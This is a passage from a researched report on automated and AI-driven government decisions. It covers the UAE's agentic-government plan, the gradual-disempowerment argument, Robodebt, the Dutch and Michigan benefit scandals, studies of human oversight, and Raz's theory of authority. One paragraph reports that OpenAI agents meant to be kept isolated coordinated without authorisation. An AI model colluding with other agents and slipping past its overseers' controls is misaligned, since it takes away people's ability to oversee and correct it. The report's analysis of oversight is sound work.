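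It is also unclear how far the government has accepted responsibility for its agents' mistakes. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that if something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the agent is responsible. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes almost the same words to Gabon's digital minister, who was on the same panel and also wanted agents' actions to be reversible. The remark would be close to a promise if Al Olama made it, but only advice if it came from a visiting minister. Aben Pagar, a risk consultant, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that people should be able to challenge AI-influenced decisions "where necessary". None of these statements specifies where a resident should send an appeal.

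### When institutions stop needing people

The UAE's plan has authors, a budget and a deadline. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over governments and markets without any plan at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and markets serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
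2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because states and firms need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI becomes able to do more of this work cheaply, competition pushes organisations to replace people with it.
4. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
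5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. Companies that employ hardly anyone could, for example, use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The second premise is easiest to see in a government office. Suppose a minister orders 500 benefits clerks to reject valid claims. Some will refuse, some will work slowly and one may call a newspaper, so the minister has to consider what the clerks will tolerate. If AI agents do the work, the order can take effect that afternoon. The agents' developer may have trained them to refuse such orders, but then a company decides which orders a government can carry out.

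The third premise is stronger for firms than for ministries. A bank that takes two days to review a loan may lose customers to one that answers in a minute, but a passport office has no competitors. Governments doMeasure themselves against one another, however. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that the UAE's plan would probably become the standard for other Gulf states, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear the same thing on a larger scale. The UAE has also created a kind of competition inside its government by judging ministers on speed.

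The fourth premise is more doubtful. Governments pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote, have relatives and hold legal rights. If those protections remain, people might keep their influence even when nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues reply that nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't need people, so it is hard to judge how much that need matters. Pensioners still live among workers on whom the state depends.

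Oil-rich states are an imperfect comparison. Political scientists have long argued that a government with oil income needs less tax from its citizens and is therefore less accountable to them, though the evidence is disputed. The UAE grew rich on oil and has treated its citizens generously. WAM reports that one housing programme has approved more than 75,000 grants of support since 1999, worth over AED 54 billion (about US$15 billion). A state can evidently look after people without relying on their taxes, but those people then depend on its rulers choosing to continue.

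Every premise could be true without producing a central decision-maker. Thousands of firms and agencies could each stop paying attention to people without any one of them directing the rest. Chin and colleagues make the related argument that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, simply because AI disrupts the arrangements they relied on. For decisions to become centralised as well, many organisations would have to depend on the same source of advice or instructions.

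### The emperor's red brush

A shared adviser could acquire that kind of power while officials still signed every decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, using an example from Chinese history. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He and his successors could not read everything that arrived from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

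Under the earlier Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gradually gained the power to choose which ones he saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, news of a famine could not affect his decision to approve a war if it reached him afterward.

Niu compares the secretaries with language models that draft letters and decisions, and the eunuchs with software that searches a large archive and shows an official the few documents it ranks highest. The official can reject a draft, but she would then have to find the documents the software left out and write a new decision herself. Suppose she receives 300 drafts in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to check one properly. She can check 24 and has to approve or reject the other 276 largely on trust. The same software may also have chosen which 24 she checked.

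The UAE Cabinet is about to try something similar. In September it approved a system of 32 AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and recommend what to do, using "an approved set of inputs and sources". It also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. Ministers formally keep the right to decide, but if Niu is right, whoever approves the sources would hold much of the practical power. The advisers could also give every minister the same account of a proposal. Ministers who rely on their own staff are more likely to hear different accounts and notice what one account leaves out.

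The historical comparison is limited because secretaries and eunuchs had careers and families to advance, and the software has neither. The people who configure the software might use it for their own ends, or they might choose its settings once and forget them. Ministers would lose some control either way, but in the second case nobody would gain it.

Niu also tests whether countries with more digitalised governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The data consist of 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu compares a United Nations index of online public services with the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI failures. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there in the following year fell by about 10 percentage points.

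That estimate falls short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The estimate from a second method passes the threshold, but it covers only six of the ten countries because the method must exclude those where the database recorded an incident every year or in no year. Across all ten, the index was not clearly related to the number of incidents per million people.

The test also measures something quite different from what the theory describes. A country can put all its forms online without any official using AI to draft a decision. The database includes failures by private companies, which a ministry's internal procedures could hardly conceal. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent observations would.

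Niu calls the exercise a plausibility check and accepts that highly digital states may have fewer recorded failures because they are safer. Niu counters with the welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, two very digital countries where harm built up for a long time before the public knew much about it. These cases show that a country with few recorded failures can still have hidden harm, but not how often this happens.

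The argument about drafts is more convincing than the statistics, and it leads to a practical proposal. Niu suggests that for every important decision the software should list the documents it found but left out, with a short reason for each. A reviewer could then discover, for instance, that the software regularly omits court rulings in favour of applicants. The UAE's control tower logs what agents do, and it would be useful to log what they leave out as well. Niu also proposes requiring officials to read a case against the draft before they approve it. That would deliberately slow them down, which is hard to reconcile with a target of halving the time government work takes.

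### How quickly would offices change?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect all of this to happen slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a capable model changes little until organisations build products around it and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners also rearranged the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

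They also think that people can control AI without watching every step. An organisation can restrict what an agent may do, audit its work and shut it off automatically when something goes wrong. They expect much of people's future work to be this kind of control, and argue that companies have a reason to pay for it, since an AI system that keeps making mistakes is bad for business.

The UAE plan partly supports both sides. Two years is a short deadline for half of a government. But Ranjan told Computer Weekly that redesigning workflows and policies is the hardest part and will take several years, even though the country already has most of the computers it needs. By October the government had announced agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, which is well under half of what it does.

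Slow adoption would give people time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's commercial argument is the better reply, because it explains why organisations would keep people involved. It is strongest when an organisation loses money from its own errors. A bank loses money if its agent approves bad loans, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may save money, at least until someone appeals, so the office has much less reason to pay for careful oversight.

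A government could also hand over nearly all its routine decisions to AI agents and still be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, as long as it could set new goals and reliably achieve them. If the Cabinet changed the rules for work permits and the agents followed the new rules the next day, the Cabinet would arguably have more control than it did over a slow bureaucracy. Applicants could have less control, because they could no longer ask a clerk to make an exception.

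Experts disagreed about this well before governments began to use agents. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes. Pew did not select the experts at random, so the figures describe only those who replied. The experts answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

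### Rivals with the same adviser

Agents will also work for people who want different things, which is another reason to doubt that they would produce a single centre. A tax office can use an agent to look for unpaid tax, and a company can use one to contest the bill. A landlord's agent will try to raise a rent that the tenant's agent is trying to lower. As long as each side can instruct its own agent, neither side's agent decides for both.

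This protects people less well if only one side can afford a good agent, which may often be the case when a person applies to a ministry for benefits. Competition between organisations also underlies Kulveit and colleagues' third premise. Competition between banks makes it harder for any one bank to control all lending, but it also pushes each of them to replace its loan officers with AI.

Separate agents also do not always stay separate. Törnberg discusses a case in which OpenAI had meant to isolate agents from one another, but they coordinated without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in August 2026. Agents with different owners, however, would have more reason to work against each other.

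Like the five lenders with one model, ministries that share a model could all make the same mistake without anyone directing them. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who can't renew his residence permit because an agent misreads his employer's paperwork. If 20 ministries each run a copy of the same model, he may have to persuade each one separately that the agent is wrong.

If all 20 ministries use the model through one gateway, its operator may be able to correct the mistake for everyone at once, which would help the worker. But the operator could use the same access to make every ministry stricter with people like him. The ministries could switch to another approved model if they still employed people who understood the paperwork well enough to notice the change.

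## What happens when an automated system is wrong, and do human checks catch it?

Even a fairly accurate system wrongly flags many people when it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 1,000,000 people, and 2 per cent of them are committing fraud. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of the 20,000 fraudsters, or 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980,000 honest claimants, or 49,000 people. About 73 per cent of the 67,000 people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong.

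In general, if p is the proportion of people who offend, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If 20 per cent of claimants were committing fraud, the same software would flag 180,000 people correctly and 40,000 wrongly. At a fraud rate of 2 per cent, the agency would have to bring the software's false-alarm rate below about 1.8 per cent for even half of its flags to be correct.

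The list can still be useful. A person on it is about 13 times as likely to be a fraudster as a claimant chosen at random, so it is a good place for an investigator to start. The 49,000 people wrongly listed lose some time and privacy if an official examines each case before stopping any payments, but they lose their income if the software stops the payments itself. At an hour per case, examining all 67,000 would take about 40 full-time staff a year, and an agency that bought the software to save on staff may not want to hire them.

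### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's welfare department largely skipped such examinations between July 2015 and November 2019. Its scheme to recover overpayments, known as Robodebt, looked for debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records showed their yearly earnings. The department often divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

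Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she earns nothing while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income appears to be A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the 13 when she had no work. If her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$500 thirteen times and sends her a bill for A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

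The division is correct, so an official who checked only the sums would find no mistake. The fault is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. This assumption is especially bad for people on benefits, who often move in and out of work.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for details. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt arose and, during certain periods, gave no phone number.

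The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and the government pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. The government that set up the inquiry has given different totals for the number of victims. The minister Bill Shorten referred to 433,000, as quoted in The New Daily (2023), but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000, presumably because it defines victims more broadly.

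The inquiry, a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In the preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method got into a government scheme, but was startled by how many other things had gone wrong, including how little anyone seemed to care whether the scheme was legal. Heavy public criticism began in 2016, but the department kept relying on averaged income alone for another three years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

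The department treated Robodebt's calculation as proof that people owed money, a mistake that more accurate software would not have fixed. The department could have used the same calculation harmlessly to decide whom to ask for payslips.

### Bad software and bad law

A faulty algorithm was only one cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though people often blame it alone. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud in 2021, but most of the harm happened at least several years earlier. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

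The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications officials should examine. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they could not see why an application had scored highly. This made it hard for them to notice that nationality had affected the score.

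Small discrepancies could then leave families with ruinous debts, because for years the tax administration read the law as denying the entire benefit to parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay it all. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also suspected whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and refused payment plans to many parents they judged grossly negligent.

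Even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed the family with the missing €200 to that debt. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the penalty would have been just as severe. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee therefore blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts.

In Michigan the software was more directly at fault. From 2013 to 2015 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and, in many cases, to decide that someone had committed it. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks, repeating Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. It also sent questionnaires to people's online benefit accounts, which many no longer checked after finding work, and could treat a failure to reply within ten days as evidence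 of fraud. State law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

The Contrarian's opinion article *The Algorithm Said No* reports that an audit found 93 per cent of the system's flags were wrong and that the state paid US$20 million. The 93 per cent figure comes from the agency's review of an early batch of about 22,000 decisions that the computer had made alone. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of roughly 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part.

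The difference is large, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so it doesn't show that their involvement halved the error rate. It does show that very large numbers of wrong accusations can get through despite human involvement, as nearly 10,000 did in Michigan.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Many governments respond to such failures by requiring a person to review what the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies. He concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies required, and that the policies made matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms. Green proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that the planned oversight works. His evidence came from software older than today's language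 models, but more recent experiments generally support him.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified applicants for various jobs. With no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they picked white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, people followed them up to about 90 per cent of the time. The participants were members of the public working online, so experienced recruiters might have followed the biased advice less often.

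Professional experience does not seem to be enough for people to catch a discriminatory system. In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

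Doctors can miss errors too, even after training in how to use AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six medical cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the group with correct advice. The trial was small and had no comparison group working without advice.

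Reviewers need to distinguish the software's mistakes from its correct recommendations, not just reject some of them. If officials check the 67,000 people on the fraud list and clear one in ten regardless of guilt, they spare 4,900 innocent people, but 73 per cent of those still accused are innocent, the same proportion as before. If they instead clear 80 per cent of the innocent and only 10 per cent of the guilty, 9,800 innocent people and 16,200 fraudsters remain on the list, so 38 per cent of the accused are innocent. In both cases, officials overrule the software thousands of times, so an agency that reports only how often its staff do this hasn't shown that they improve its decisions.

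Reviewers can catch a system's errors when they know something the software does not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them reason to doubt the score.

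People and software have also worked well together in breast-cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group, with about the same rate of false alarms, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The radiologists decided whom to call back. Because the trial did not test AI deciding alone, it can't show how many of the software's mistakes they caught.

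Radiologists also have advantages that few benefits officials share. They can look at the same image as the software, and a biopsy often shows later whether they were right. An official who wrongly approves a fraud accusation may never hear about the case again.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people alone were better at the task than the AI. This is a problem for governments, which usually introduce software because they believe it decides better or faster than their staff.

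### Twenty seconds for each target

Even a capable reviewer needs time to catch a system's mistakes. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on the Israeli military's use of Lavender, software that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the military used it although an internal check had suggested it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike.

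At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 per cent were wrong, the software had misidentified 3,700 people.

The officers said they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch Lavender marking a woman, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone, and the officers described both of these mistakes. More time would have helped only if they had also looked for different evidence.

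The Israeli military disputed the account. It said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. A written rule like that does not prevent 20-second checks, and outsiders have no records that show how often each officer followed it.

Sania and colleagues count "weak user compliance" among the features that made human oversight ineffective in the systems they compared. That places much of the responsibility on the user. But if commanders demand more targets than their analysts can properly investigate, even conscientious analysts will probably fail to comply with oversight procedures, and the remedy is to limit the number of targets.

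### Assessors who can't change the answer

In Australia, an assessor interviews older people who need care at home and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, one algorithm has set each person's level of funding and another has set their priority in the queue. The assessor cannot override either result, even if it seems clinically wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that assessors still help to plan the person's care and approve some services, but only within limits set by the software.

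The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told parliament that the system contained no artificial intelligence. That may well be true, since the national audit office (ANAO) describes the tool in *Aged care single assessment system* as a "rules-based algorithm", which applies fixed rules to the answers. But if nobody may overrule the tool, the assessor is just as powerless whether it uses fixed rules or an AI model.

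Individual complaints suggest that some results were badly wrong. Scarr's *Senate Speech* describes someone with motor neurone disease who sought more support and whom the tool assessed as needing less. Social Mag reports that another family complained of a ten-to-eleven-month wait for a mother with a progressive neurological illness. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. But providers have an interest in higher funding, and a collection of complaints doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

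The tool combines 11 separate validated measures, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that their errors compound. If each measure were wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, about 43 per cent of people would have at least one wrong measurement (1 − 0.95¹¹). But many of those errors would not change the final level of funding, and others might cancel out, so only a test of the whole tool could show how often it reaches the wrong answer.

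The department and its critics disagree about whether anyone has run such a test. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate committee heard evidence that nobody had tried out the algorithm before its introduction. These claims are partly compatible, because a department can test a questionnaire without testing the rule that turns the answers into a budget. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, said the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

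The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his own report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to follow two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also said that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. He did not assess whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so his findings don't show how many people received too little care.

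The department has a serious argument for a fixed rule, because money for home care is limited and assessors with complete discretion might give more to people with persistent relatives, leaving less for everyone else in the queue. But it could let assessors override the result if they give a written reason, and audit those cases. It would also learn from those reasons where the rule works badly, and it would lose much of that evidence if it banned overrides completely.

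On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). But AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reported that the governing Labor party opposed the bill, so it would not get through parliament. Rae instead promised a way to review decisions in exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to introduce in January 2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee was still asking for the law to be changed so that assessors could overrule the tool, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* and Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

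A later review is a poor substitute for an override in some of these cases. An assessor who recognises a rapidly worsening illness could correct the priority the same day, but if the family has to ask for a review, the person's condition may get worse while they wait. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027, which could provide the missing error rate.

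### Options missing from the screen

Even an official who has the time and legal authority to decide differently may find that the software offers no way to do so. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of eCAT, a program that US examiners must use when they first decide a claim for disability benefits. It takes them through the five steps that the regulations require and prompts them to fill in certain fields. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision.

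The regulations may allow several ways of reasoning about the same evidence. If eCAT makes one of them difficult or impossible to enter, the examiner is less likely to use it, and it won't appear in the explanation. Anyone who reads the file later will see a complete argument and have no reason to suspect that the software excluded another.

Talbert's main evidence is a change in version 9.0 of the program. The agency configured that version so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use rule 204.00 to decide a claim, although the regulation stayed the same. This shows that a software update can change how officials apply a rule, but not that the change was harmful. If examiners had been using the rule by mistake, blocking it would have prevented errors. Talbert doesn't say how many claims the update affected.

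The article's example from immigration enforcement is stronger, as Talbert acknowledges. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment to help decide whether to detain people while their cases continue. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the software could make, and one study estimated that the number of releases fell by half. Officers could still choose release, but they did not have to become stricter to choose it much less often once the software stopped suggesting it.

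Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* is concerned with officials who cannot check the drafts that software gives them. But an official who understands the case may still find that the software's list lacks the right answer. A "none of these" box with space for an explanation would let her record another answer and would show the agency how often its list is incomplete. But if that option requires a page of reasons and the others take one click, many busy officials will probably avoid it.

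### A right to override

These checks all depend on officials. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving the public a part in stopping automated systems that run buildings, electricity supplies and traffic lights. There are three levels of authority:

| Who may act | When | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
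| A designated city official | Harm or poor service beyond an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| A standing board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Each override switches the system to a simpler mode that engineers have tested in advance instead of turning it off, since traffic lights that go dark may be more dangerous than unfair ones. In a building, for example, the simpler mode would keep occupied rooms between 20 and 24°C. Any resident could request an override, and the city would have to publish a notice and a report each time it used one.

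To decide when to act, the system would monitor how unevenly it treats people. For a power shortage, it would calculate

disparity = share of the protected group's demand left unmet / share of everyone else's demand left unmet

The protected group is customers with medical or accessibility needs. A value of 1 means that both groups lose the same share of their electricity. Mushkani suggests an override when the protected group loses 1.2 times the share that the other group loses, but leaves each city to set its own limit.

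Mushkani tested the procedure in three computer simulations. In the first, a power company had to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours over a day. The original controller took 49.7 megawatt-hours from the protected group, although everyone else used about three times as much electricity. The disparity was 5.61. With the override, the protected group lost 14.2 megawatt-hours and the disparity fell to 0.69. The total cut stayed the same, so other customers' losses rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours.

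In the second simulation, the heating in a community centre dropped at 8 p.m. although older people stayed until 10. An override kept them warm for those two hours and raised the building's energy use by 77 kilowatt-hours, or about 1 per cent. In the third, traffic lights at 16 junctions switched to a fixed timetable that gave pedestrians a turn in every cycle. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose from 48 to 54 seconds.

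These results show that the simpler modes can protect particular groups with modest downsides under the conditions Mushkani chose. They are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real city, because all the data were artificial and the original electricity controller's cost weights put the protected group at a disadvantage from the start. With a better controller, an override would have less to correct.

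The simulations also did not test whether people would use the power well. The published procedure applies the simpler mode whenever a monitor crosses its limit, so no engineer had to decide whether an alarm was real and no board had to agree on a hold. Community organisations and city staff helped design the monitors and rehearse the procedure, but the measured improvements come from the software, so they are stronger evidence for the automatic safeguard than for human oversight.

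Mushkani offers a proof that if the simpler mode keeps the disparity below its limit at every moment, it also does so over any period. The proof fails if the two groups use electricity at different times. Suppose that in one hour the protected group wants 80 megawatt-hours and everyone else wants 20, and the company cuts both by half. In the next hour the protected group wants 20 and everyone else wants 80, and the company cuts nothing. The groups received equal treatment in each hour, yet the protected group lost 40 of its 100 megawatt-hours and everyone else lost 10 of theirs. The disparity over the two hours is 4, above the limit of 1.2. The guarantee holds if the groups' demands stay in proportion, and a city could avoid the problem by monitoring the running total as well.

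The procedure would have done little for the Colorado householders whose thermostats Xcel locked. It covers systems that a city runs or contracts for, which may not include a private utility's programme. Even if it applied, a resident could only file a request, and a civic board would be unlikely to meet before the evening. The engineer on duty could act at once, but the proposal reserves that power for immediate risks to safety or to the system itself. The engineer would also work for the company that had locked the thermostats.

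## Does handing over decisions cost people their autonomy or a government its legitimacy?

Better checks could make automated decisions more accurate, but some people would object to a central system even if it never made a mistake. They worry partly about autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgement, and partly about legitimacy, a government's right to make decisions that people must obey.

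### The case for delegation

A woman who pays an accountant to fill in her tax return gives up dozens of small decisions but little control over her life. She chose the accountant, can dismiss him, and spends the evening on something she cares about more. Delegating like this is a way of exercising autonomy, and it makes little difference whether she uses an accountant or software.

Authority that people did not choose is harder to justify. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this claim against the reply of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who treated authority as a service to the people who obey it. Raz's "service conception" has two main conditions, which Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains roughly as follows:

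1. By following the authority, a person acts better on the reasons she already has than she would by relying on her own judgement.
2. In the matter at hand, acting well on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

Traffic lights easily meet both conditions. A driver wants to get home without a crash, and the lights help her do so. Few people care about deciding for themselves when to cross a junction. Software that chose people's spouses would fail the second condition even if the marriages it arranged were happier.

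Raz holds that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces the reasons it was based on, much as a judge's verdict ends the argument between the parties. There is a good statistical case for deferring in this way, though it can seem servile. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time and a person does so 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. In 100 cases they disagree 34 times, and the software is right in 27 of those. The person gets 90 cases right if she always follows the software, but only 80 if she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements.

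If she caught five of the software's ten errors and wrongly overruled it once, she would do better still, getting 94 right. The philosopher Travis Quigley makes a similar objection to Raz, arguing that people are likely to get better results from an automatic habit of obeying, which they can break when necessary, than from ruling out their own reasons altogether. A driver with this habit stops at red lights without thinking but will edge past one to let an ambulance through. If Quigley is right, the service conception supports giving people an override.

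The result of Raz's test also varies from person to person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he observed that most people have reason to defer to the government about the safety of medicines, but an expert on medicines may not. Likewise, if software is right 90 per cent of the time on average, most people may have reason to defer to it, but not those whose circumstances it handles badly. A single system with authority over work, housing and health would have to meet the conditions separately for each person and each subject.

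Accuracy is also not enough to give a system legitimate authority over people. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A model that predicts floods well has theoretical authority, but it would need something more before it could legitimately order a family to leave their home.

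People must also be able to tell whether an authority meets the conditions. Placani doubts that they usually can, partly because it is often unclear what counts as acting better on one's reasons. She argues that meeting Raz's first condition gives people grounds only to act as if an authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. An agency could make its authority easier to assess by publishing its software's error rates for different kinds of applicants, but those rates would not help an applicant decide how much her independence is worth.

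The service conception fits refusals less well than orders. A red light is an order to stop, so it makes sense to ask whether a driver does better by obeying it. But a claimant who is refused a benefit has nothing to obey. The refusal divides money between her and other people, so justifying it has to include showing that the division is fair.

### What consent requires

Consent is not one of Raz's two conditions. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he discusses the common criticism that political authority needs a special bond between a government and its people, perhaps consent or membership of a community. But consent does matter when a person hands a decision to a company, and several things can make that consent nearly worthless.

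Someone who delegates decisions has to know what she is handing over, which many of the Colorado customers with locked thermostats did not. She also needs a practical way to take the decisions back. An accountant's client can collect her papers and go to someone else, but a person whose software has managed her finances for ten years may be unable to move the records, or may no longer understand them.

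Real alternatives also matter for autonomy. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but he is not autonomous, because none of his choices matters much. Similarly, a tenant might be free to adjust every setting in an app but have no choice about using it, because every landlord in town requires it.

People cannot switch from the tax office to a competitor, but in a democracy voters can change the rules and individuals can appeal, which partly makes up for the lack of choice. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition, that an authority helps people act on their reasons, does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, a tax algorithm could meet that condition for everyone and still lack legitimacy that a vote in parliament would have given it.

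### Steering without orders

Software can change what people do without ordering them to do anything. In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for changing how people encounter a choice without removing any options or adding significant cost. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers.

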